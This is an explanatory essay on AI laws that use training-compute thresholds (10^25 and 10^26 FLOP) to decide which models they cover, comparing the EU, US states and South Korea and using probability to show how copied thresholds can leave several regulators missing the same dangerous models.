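# Do Copied Training-Compute Thresholds Make AI Regulators Miss the Same Models?

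## What is a compute threshold, and what would it mean for regulators to share a blind spot?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation written into an AI law. The law's strictest duties, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents, apply only to developers who use more than that amount to train a model. Lawmakers have tended to settle on the same few numbers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, as having "emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny". According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, California and New York both use that threshold, while the European Union (EU) uses 10^25, a tenth as much.

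Suppose a developer trains a model with 5×10^25 operations, and the model turns out to be good enough at hacking to help a small criminal group shut down a hospital network. California and New York both have frontier AI laws with a threshold of 10^26 operations, so both thresholds exclude the model, and the second adds nothing to the first. If New York had used a different test, such as the number of users or the results of a hacking evaluation, its law might have covered the model.

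The worry about copied thresholds is that regulators could all miss the same models. Copying also has clear benefits, because developers then have only one threshold to plan around. How much the worry should count depends on exactly what the regulators copied and which models fall below the threshold.

### Counting operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. People often confuse it with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled and chip performance to the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip that performs 312 trillion operations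 per second, or about 1.9×10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations.

For language models there is a simple estimate. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre with the same main title as Heim and Koessler's paper, build the estimate up from the cost of one token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many, or four. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

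C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

C ≈ 6 × (4×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 FLOP

This model is well above the EU's line and well below California's, and its training compute is close to that of a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues apply the formula to Llama 3.1 405B and get 3.8×10^25, about 6 percent below the 4.06×10^25 from a more detailed calculation. The European Commission (2025), whose guidelines for model providers include the same formula, accepts estimates within 30 percent. An error that large would still leave the 3.6×10^25 model between the two lines.

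A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters for any given token, so N in the formula should count only those. The formula also omits some computation that grows with text length, which matters if a developer trains mostly on very long documents.

The other method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the fraction of that peak the chips achieve. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of peak, a cluster of that size would perform 3.6×10^25 operations in about 64 days. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, even where researchers had to guess some of the inputs. That agreement is good enough for most purposes, but the hacking model in the opening example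 is also only a factor of two from the 10^26 line.

### Why lawmakers count compute

Lawmakers would like to measure how dangerous a model is, but nobody can do that directly before the model exists. So they use a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Heim and Koessler argue for training compute largely because developers can estimate it early, with a few multiplications. A developer has to plan for chips long before it has a model to test, whereas capability tests need a trained model and user numbers exist only after release.

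In principle, outsiders can check the result. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer ran and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or model design. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the regimes it compared rely on developers' self-reported figures, and that none had set up an independent technical way to verify them.

Compute thresholds also spare small developers, such as university laboratories, which would not spend enough on training to cross one by accident. At the chip rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $70 million, before salaries and experiments.

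Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because the two are connected only through a chain of loose correlations. More training compute lowers a model's loss, meaning its error in predicting data. Lower loss tends to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to go with greater risk. This last correlation depends heavily on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well their targets can defend themselves.

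They concluded that the consequences of crossing a threshold should match the quality of the evidence. A crude proxy can justify cheap and reversible duties, such as telling the government about the model, evaluating it, and taking a few precautions. Whether costly safeguards are necessary should then depend on the evaluation results. On this view, a compute threshold is a first filter. Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration before it starts a full ecological risk assessment, and EU law requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks.

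Other work has reached similar conclusions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argued that compute should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepted compute thresholds as an inexpensive initial screen, if lawmakers use them at all. However, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) records that some researchers would avoid them altogether. It also notes that compute is easy to measure but may track risk poorly, while data on how people use a released model can track risk well but may be hard to obtain.

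The filter argument works better for one kind of mistake than the other. If a harmless model crosses the line, evaluators find little to worry about and the regulator can lift the extra duties. The mistake wastes time and money. If a dangerous model stays below the line, evaluators never see it, so improving the second stage doesn't help. The regulator needs another way to bring the model in. In the EU, the Commission can classify a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its number of users, but somebody has to notice the model first.

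### Misses, false alarms and shared blind spots

A law's *scope rule* determines which models or developers the law covers. It may use compute, revenue, users, capability or official designation, and many laws combine several of these. A *miss* (false negative) is a dangerous model that the rule doesn't cover, and a *false alarm* (false positive) is a harmless model that it does.

Moving a compute threshold reduces one of these errors but increases the other. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, arguing that 10^25 would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The change would reduce false alarms, but it would also remove the 3.6×10^25 model from the EU's automatic coverage. If that model were dangerous, EU and California regulators would then both miss it, unless the Commission designated it separately.

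A *correlated blind spot* is a kind of dangerous model that several regulators miss for the same reason. Suppose one state misses a dangerous model because its training compute is under 10^26 FLOP, and another, which regulates by revenue, misses it because the developer is a small start-up. Because these failures have separate causes, the revenue rule will still cover the next dangerous model if a large company trains it with 5×10^25 FLOP. If both states had used the 10^26 threshold, both would miss that model too.

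For copied thresholds to produce this kind of failure, three conditions have to hold:

1. The rules share a cause of error. Something about the way they select models goes wrong in the same direction in each jurisdiction.
2. Dangerous models fall where that error lies. If every model capable of serious harm took more than 10^26 operations to train, any number of identical lines at 10^26 would do no damage.
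3. No other rule covers those models. The gap might be closed by a lower threshold abroad, a power of designation, or a law that applies whatever the model's size.

The opening example meets the shared-error condition because the two states use the same line. It assumes that a model below the line can be dangerous. Whether that is realistic is an empirical question, and the answer changes as developers learn to get more capability from the same compute. The example also leaves out other jurisdictions, so it ignores that the EU's 10^25 line would cover the hacking model if the developer offered it there.

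### Same number, same metric, same count

"The same threshold" can mean three different things, and they do not create the same blind spots.

The narrowest way for regulators to share a blind spot is to use the same number. If two regulators both set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, they both leave out every model below it. If one of them moves to 10^25, they both leave out only the models below 10^25. Copying the number therefore adds the models between the two thresholds to the shared gap, including the 3.6×10^25 model and the hacking model. Both regulators leave out models below the lower threshold, such as one trained with 5×10^24 FLOP, even when their numbers differ.

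Regulators may also share a metric, in this case training compute, even if their thresholds differ. Some dangerous models are so small that no practical compute threshold would catch them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules. When researchers set it to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known biochemical agents. A general threshold low enough to cover such tools would also cover a great many harmless models.

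Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers a question or carries out a task. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the EU's law, the former US executive order on AI and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none imposes any duty based on this computation. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model can make many attempts at each answer. Regulators who measure training compute will all overlook that substitution, whether they set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26. Adding a capability test would help much more than changing the threshold.

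A threshold also depends on which compute is counted, a detail the headline figure rarely shows. California counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, according to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training, the large initial run, because they wrote that later stages usually added around 1 percent, and at most about 14 percent in the large cases they knew of. That reasoning is now dated, since Erben and colleagues put the later share at roughly 20 percent for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

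If a developer uses 9×10^25 FLOP on pre-training and 2×10^25 on later stages, California counts both, for a total of 1.1×10^26, and the model exceeds the state's 10^26 threshold. A regulator with the same threshold that counted only pre-training would get 9×10^25 and leave the model out, even though the two laws would look identical in a table of thresholds.

Regulators with different thresholds can also share a counting rule, and with it a source of error. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that privately generates 100 synthetic training examples and keeps the best 10 must count the computation behind all 100. If the synthetic data are publicly accessible, it doesn't have to count any of that computation. It also doesn't have to count the computation used to train the "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger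 one. A distilled model can therefore have a modest official total even when its abilities come largely from a parent far above the threshold. Any regulator that adopted the same exclusion would undercount the same distilled models, whether its threshold was 10^25 or 10^26.

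## Which jurisdictions use a compute threshold, and how much did they copy?

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered US law on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety. The order required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training, or planning to train, a very large model, how they were protecting it from theft, and how it had performed in safety tests. Until Commerce defined which models this covered, as the order required, the duty applied by default to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Commerce proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalized it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then lawmakers elsewhere had begun to copy the 10^26 threshold.

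### The European Union

European negotiators were settling the terms of the EU's AI Act in the same weeks. The order's threshold became a benchmark for them, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. They kept the metric but chose a lower threshold.

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model above that figure normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into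 images or video. Its developer has only basic duties on documentation and copyright, unless the model poses systemic risk.

The 10^25 threshold creates a rebuttable presumption. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold on its own initiative, or after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, how autonomously the model can act, and how many people and businesses use it. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A hacking model trained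 with 5×10^24 FLOP could therefore be subject to the EU's strictest duties.

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new law, through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The AI Act lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a fixed period.

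### California

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, using the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations. The final version added a condition that the computing used to train the model cost more than $100 million. For developers who fine-tuned a covered model, it set lower thresholds of 3×10^25 operations and $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting in part that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous".

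A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, with the same 10^26 threshold. The law's text, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". That wording, including the unusual mention of integer operations, comes directly from the executive order.

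SB 53 requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a short report on it at release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of its risk assessments.

California's legislators acknowledged this gap in the findings at the start of the law. They wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary. An earlier draft gave the attorney general a role in identifying such developers. According to CSIS, the attorney general would have reported to the legislature, but covering more developers would have required a new statute. The enacted version dropped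 that role and requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, though only the legislature can adopt them.

The department must consider how easily outsiders can verify whether a model is covered, and whether a developer can know this before training begins. It must also consider thresholds in international standards and align with any federal definition as far as that suits the purposes of SB 53, so California's procedure for revising its threshold includes some copying.

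### New York

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. It also used 10^26, but with a different scope rule. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the versions, describes a $100 million cost condition like SB 1047's and a second way for a model to qualify, through knowledge distillation from a frontier model. CSIS adds that a distilled model had to cost at least $5 million in compute.

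At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, $5 million bought roughly 7×10^24 FLOP. The New York law could therefore have covered a distilled model trained with 8×10^24 FLOP, which is below both the EU's and California's thresholds. The law would have applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so it was aimed at large companies, but it would still have covered a kind of model that SB 53 leaves out.

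Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, dates the final signature to 27 March 2026. The amendments replaced the cost condition and the distillation route with California's definition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that California's text also replaced much of the rest of the bill, though some New York provisions survived. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

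The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is closely based on California's SB 53. Its definition of a frontier model, its rule about which compute to count and its $500 million revenue test all match. It also copies California's first legislative finding, that the state is leading the world in AI through companies large and small and its remarkable universities, replacing "California" with "New York". The drafters left out California's finding about dangerous models from smaller companies or behind the frontier, so New York's law doesn't mention this gap in its coverage, which California's law shares.

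CSIS suggests that New York's legislators probably dropped distillation because they realized that developers could find other ways to make small, powerful models. But that would be a reason to widen the rule rather than delete it. The governor's conditions offer a simpler explanation. Most of the amendments brought the act into line with California's, and Hochul said the result gave the leading technology states a common benchmark. If the aim was to match California, New York gave up a rule with different gaps for the sake of consistency, regardless of the rule's merits.

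### Illinois

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law as "modeled in significant part" on the Californian and New York acts. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) also describes it as modeled on the other two states' laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's compute definition and counting rule almost word for word, along with the revenue test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found the definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" too.

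Illinois could have based its threshold on spending instead of FLOPs. CSIS describes two bills that use only spending on compute, an earlier one in Illinois (H.B. 3506) and a pending one in Michigan (H.B. 4668). The Michigan bill would cover a developer that has spent more than $5 million on a model and more than $100 million on models over the previous 12 months. Cost is closely related to compute, since it is roughly the number of operations multiplied by the price of each one. But a rule that adds up a company's spending over a year can cover a developer that runs hundreds of modest experiments, which a rule about single models can't do. No state has enacted such a rule so far.

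The three state laws differ more in what they require than in whom they cover. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, while California gives them 15 days. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers, but New York dropped its protections in the amendments. Only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. CSIS concluded from a wider comparison that governments are converging on how to govern frontier models and diverging on which models to govern. That holds when the sample includes the EU and the failed or pending bills, but the enacted state laws show the opposite pattern, since the states copied the scope rule and set different duties.

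### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, leaves the threshold to a government decree. Officials announced a figure of 10^26 on 17 September 2025. According to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, the figure reflected a US national security memorandum, and officials knew it was looser than the EU's. Governor Newsom did not sign California's SB 53 until twelve days after the announcement. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), released in November, lists California's 10^26 as a precedent beside the EU's 10^25. It attributes the choice to "overseas regulatory trends" and advances in technology, and gives the US standard as its example, although the executive order that set that standard had been revoked almost ten months earlier.

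Under South Korea's final decree, the rules cover a model only if it meets the compute threshold, uses state-of-the-art technology, and is likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* confirms that a model must meet all three criteria, and includes effects on life and safety in the third. The Korean rules are therefore narrower than the compute threshold alone suggests. The other two criteria can only exempt models above the threshold, whereas the EU can use other evidence to cover a model below its own.

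*South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the threshold is so high that very few models will ever qualify. In September 2025, South Korean officials believed that no model in the world met it. Yet estimates from the research group Epoch AI, cited by CSIS, put Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, all public by then, above 10^26. Those are outside estimates, and the disagreement shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold when developers don't publish their compute.

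The rule for counting training compute is still unsettled. The Business Software Alliance's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), an industry response, quotes the draft notice that the ministry published in 2026. Under the draft, any training-related computation would count, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning, unless it made "no substantial contribution" to the model's capabilities. The alliance objected that businesses could not tell what counts as substantial. It also expects a government working group to consider whether cumulative compute is still an appropriate test.

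### The thresholds compared

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | What counts | Further conditions | Who can change the number | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 (10^23 for biological sequence models) | Computing power used in training, with no further detail | None | Commerce Department | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 | Pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, except for publicly accessible synthetic data | None, but developers can rebut and the Commission can designate smaller models | Commission, by delegated act | 2 August 2025 |
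| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 | As above | Generates language, or images or video from text | Commission, by revising the guidelines | August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 | Training, with a separate line of 3×10^25 for fine-tuning | More than $100 million in compute ($10 million for fine-tuning) | A state agency, from 2027 | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications; no mention of synthetic data | More than $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Legislature, with yearly official recommendations | 1 January 2026 |
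| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Same wording as California | Same as California | Legislature, with yearly official recommendations from 2028 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Same wording as California | Same as California | Legislature, with yearly official recommendations from 2029 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 or more | Cumulative training compute; the draft notice includes data pre-processing and fine-tuning | State-of-the-art technology and likely widespread, significant effects | Government, by amending the decree | 22 January 2026, with fines suspended for at least a year |

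The tenfold difference between the EU and US state thresholds substantially changes how many models they cover. According to CSIS, Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26 in May 2026. All of these would exceed the EU's threshold, but only the three above 10^26 would exceed the US states' threshold.

Because the three state laws use identical wording on what to count, they also share an ambiguity. Suppose one company trains and releases a model using 9×10^25 FLOP, and a second company adds 2×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The laws count the original training run and any later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the second company must include the first company's compute, it has a frontier model at 1.1×10^26 FLOP. If it counts only its own, neither company has one. Cooley advises companies that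 modify frontier models to check whether they are covered, but the statutes don't settle which way to count. In the EU, the original model would already be well above the threshold. The Commission's guidelines make the second company responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, and here it uses 22 percent.

New York and California could end up applying the same words differently, because New York's regulator could clarify them by rule. The RAISE Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, and Cooley notes that California's agency has no similar power.

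### Countries without a threshold

Several major jurisdictions have not adopted a compute threshold. In July 2024 the UK government promised to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but it had introduced no bill by the end of 2025 and relied on voluntary testing with its AI Security Institute. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 to promote research and use of the technology. The law lets the government investigate problems and give guidance, but it doesn't provide for fines.

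China, a major AI power, sets the scope of its generative AI rules without a compute threshold. The rules, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whatever the size of the model. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm with the authorities. The rules therefore cover a small model behind a public chatbot but not a very large one that a company uses only internally, the reverse of what would happen in California. China's concerns are also different, since its rules deal largely with content and public order.

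### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

Neither the executive order nor the AI Act includes an analysis of how much compute it takes to make a dangerous model. The EU's number does at least have an official explanation. In questions and answers on the Act published in December 2023, the Commission explained that 10^25 captured the most advanced models of the day, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. It added that nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough, so it was reasonable to place extra duties on their developers. Officials therefore chose the number to fit the models they wanted to cover.

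The order gives no reasons for choosing 10^26, but a comparison with GPT-4 suggests one. Epoch AI estimates that model's training compute, in 2023, at about 2×10^25. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is half that, and the American threshold is five times it. The White House could reasonably have chosen 10^26 if it wanted advance notice of the next generation of models without imposing new duties on any already on the market. The EU wanted to cover the current leading models, so it needed a lower threshold. The difference between the two thresholds may have more to do with purpose than with any disagreement over risk.

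The study by Erben and colleagues appeared only after the Act was in force. The expert report that advised California's legislators discussed the metric but did not derive the figure of 10^26. That figure was originally chosen to exceed every existing model, but several models had passed it by the time the states adopted it in 2025 and 2026, so it then separated the largest models from the rest.

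The states did not copy the executive order's lower threshold of 10^23 for biological models, which might help someone design a pathogen even if trained with a small fraction of a chatbot's compute. SB 53 covers only "foundation models", which must be trained on broad data and designed for general use, so it excludes a specialized biology model however much compute it took to train. New York and Illinois copied that definition.

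### Why lawmakers copy

Policy diffusion is political scientists' term for the spread of a rule from one government to another. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) distinguished four ways it happens. Governments may learn from whether a policy worked elsewhere, compete by adjusting their rules to avoid losing business to their neighbours, imitate a government they want to resemble regardless of what the policy achieved, or be coerced by a more powerful government. Shipan and Volden studied the spread of antismoking rules among the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence for all four. Imitation faded faster than the others, and larger cities were better at learning and less open to outside pressure.

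Learning in this sense was hardly possible for compute thresholds. All three models that Epoch AI places above 10^26 came out after Trump revoked the executive order, so nobody could study how the federal threshold had worked on released models. New York adopted California's definition less than three months after SB 53 took effect, and California's first public summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. But lawmakers could learn what was politically possible. CSIS observes that the most demanding state proposals failed while the more modest ones became law, and SB 53 itself was a response to the veto of an earlier bill.

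Competition fits South Korea best. Its ministry described the decree as promoting industry rather than regulating it, and it listed two foreign thresholds and adopted the one that would burden fewer companies. New York looks more like imitation because it borrowed legislative findings, though a wish to spare companies a second set of definitions would have produced the same text. There was also some federal pressure, because the White House wants Congress to override state AI laws and has a better argument if one state's law differs greatly from the others.

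CSIS prefers to call the process "coevolution", and adds that many of the same people worked on several of the rules, a cause that the four mechanisms partly miss. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford vice-chaired another of the code's working groups and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned after the veto. State lawmakers also coordinated with one another, and the same few companies lobbied all of them. Two governments could therefore choose the same threshold without looking at each other's laws if they took advice from the same experts.

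### Seven laws, how many judgments?

The repeated 10^26 in the table may come from governments copying one another, rather than from each examining the question and reaching the same answer. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how this can happen. In an information cascade, people decide one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones chose but not their evidence. After a few decisions, it becomes rational for the next person to follow the others and ignore their own evidence.

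Suppose that legislatures decide in turn whether to adopt a threshold that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has its own evidence, which points to the correct answer 70 percent of the time.

1. The first legislature has nothing else to go on, so it follows its own evidence.
2. If the second legislature's evidence agrees with what the first one did, it does the same. If its evidence disagrees, the two cancel out and it may as well toss a coin.
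3. If the first two both adopted, the third can infer that the first had favourable evidence and the second probably did too. Together these outweigh its own evidence even if that is unfavourable, so it adopts in any case.
4. The fourth knows that the third would have adopted whatever its evidence. It learns nothing new from the third adoption, so it is in the same position and adopts as well.

The probability that a bad threshold gets past the first two legislatures is

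0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195

or about one in five, and all the later ones then adopt it. Over a long series, the legislatures settle on the right answer about 75 percent of the time, hardly better than the 70 percent that the first one manages alone. If seven legislatures each followed their own evidence and took a majority vote, they would be right about 87 percent of the time.

Cascades depend on hidden evidence. If the first government publishes its analysis, later ones can add their own evidence to it instead of guessing from the decision alone. There was no published analysis for the 10^26 threshold, which is the situation the cascade model assumes.

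The model also fits less well because it assumes that each legislature is only trying to be right. New York also wanted to match California, and a state with that aim may copy a number it doubts. Either way, an observer learns almost nothing new from the later adoption about whether the number is good. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch found that cascades are fragile, since everyone in them knows how little evidence they rest on, and one good public study can reverse them. But states that copy in order to match may keep the number even after such a study, because any state that changed it alone would give up the common rule.

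California, New York and Illinois use the same number, metric and counting rule, almost word for word, and attach the same revenue condition. South Korea uses the same number and metric, but its draft counting rule mentions data preparation and is closer to the EU's. The EU shares only the metric with the rest. In 2023, the EU made its own judgment about where the threshold belongs. For 10^26, it is hard to find any independent judgment beyond the White House's original choice of that number as a default. South Korea's ministry compared foreign numbers before picking one, but nothing in its release suggests that it worked out its own.

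## When do several regulators miss the same model?

In an information cascade, several legislatures can end up with the same threshold even though only the first chose it independently. How much protection is lost depends on how often their scope rules miss the same dangerous models, and this loss can be calculated with basic probability theory.

### The chance that both miss

If two regulators' scope rules each miss a dangerous model with probability p, then p reflects uncertainty about which models developers will build. The compute threshold itself is not random, since any given model is either above it or below it. If p is 0.2, each rule leaves out one in five of the dangerous models that developers will build, and nobody knows yet which ones.

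The correlation between the two regulators' misses, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), measures how far they coincide. It is 1 if both always miss the same dangerous models, and 0 if a miss by one gives no information about the other. The probability that both miss is

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two regulators each miss a model with probability p, and their errors are independent, both miss it with probability p². Shared errors raise that probability by the covariance of the misses, which is at most p(1 − p), when every miss is shared. A positive correlation ρ is the covariance divided by that maximum.

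For p = 0.2, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Calculation | Probability that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 + 0 × 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.04 + 1 × 0.16 | 0.20 |

Two regulators whose misses have a correlation of 1 miss as many dangerous models together as one would alone. If each misses 20 percent of dangerous models and the correlation is 0.5, both miss 12 percent, three times the 4 percent that independent regulators would both miss. Once one of them has missed a model, the other has a 60 percent chance (0.12 / 0.2) of having missed it too, instead of 20 percent.

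Statisticians use the same arithmetic for pairs of diagnostic tests. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an infection in French sheep, gives a more general version for tests with different miss rates. The chance that both tests miss an infected animal is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance. The covariance is usually positive if the tests resemble each other. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* explains that tests built on similar principles tend to be wrong about the same animals.

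More regulators help less than one might expect. Suppose that for half of all dangerous models, every regulator's rule gives the same result, and for the other half the results are independent. Any two regulators then have a correlation of 0.5. The probability that three of them all miss is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.104

Three independent regulators would all miss the same model only 0.8 percent of the time. Ten correlated regulators would still all miss it just over 10 percent of the time, because that rate can't fall below the chance of a failure they all share. A long list of AI laws may therefore give little more protection than two of them.

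### What independence costs

Regulators that make different errors also cover more harmless models between them. Suppose two regulators each cover 10 percent of harmless models. If they always agree, 10 percent of harmless models face strict duties from at least one of them. If their errors are independent, the share is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous models are. If 10 of 100 models are dangerous, moving from complete agreement to independence brings an average of 1.6 more dangerous models and 8.1 more harmless ones under at least one law, or about five extra false alarms for each extra catch. If only one in 100 is dangerous, there are about 56 extra false alarms for each extra catch. Regulators might accept even that ratio for cheap duties such as an evaluation, but they are unlikely to accept it for expensive security measures.

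These figures assume that regulators' decisions are equally correlated on dangerous and harmless models, but the two correlations can differ. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) treats them separately. If a positive result on either test is enough for a diagnosis, the best pair of tests misses different sick patients but wrongly flags the same healthy ones. For regulators, that would mean rules that miss different dangerous models but wrongly flag the same harmless ones.

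Repeating a single test can have the opposite effect. Fanshawe's team studied 1,309 patients with symptoms who had taken a stool test for bowel cancer twice. Ten had cancer. The first test found nine of them, and the repeat found eight of the same nine but missed the tenth again. The repeat also added 48 false alarms to the 129 from the first round. If the tests had been independent, the two together would have been expected to catch 99 percent of cancers, but they caught 90 percent. Ten cancers are too few for a reliable estimate, but there were enough false alarms to show the drawback of repeating the test.

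A stool test can vary from one sample to the next, but a copied compute threshold gives the same result in every state that counts operations the same way. A model trained with 5×10^25 operations is below a 10^26 threshold in all of them. The copy therefore catches no new models and raises no new false alarms, except where it covers a developer that the original law doesn't.

### Why compute thresholds are nested

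Researchers usually have to estimate the correlation between two tests from data, but much of the correlation between compute thresholds follows from how they work. If regulators count compute in the same way, every model above 10^26 is also above 10^25, so the two thresholds together cover exactly the models that the lower one covers alone.

A regulator that changes its threshold therefore catches models the others miss only if its new threshold is the lowest. If California lowered its threshold to 3×10^25, it would get its own reports on more models from a developer that operates in both California and the EU, but all of those models would already be above the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the EU instead raised its threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommended, that developer's models between 10^25 and 10^26 would lose automatic coverage in both places. Regulators with higher thresholds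 depend on the one with the lowest to cover models below their own, whether or not they planned to.

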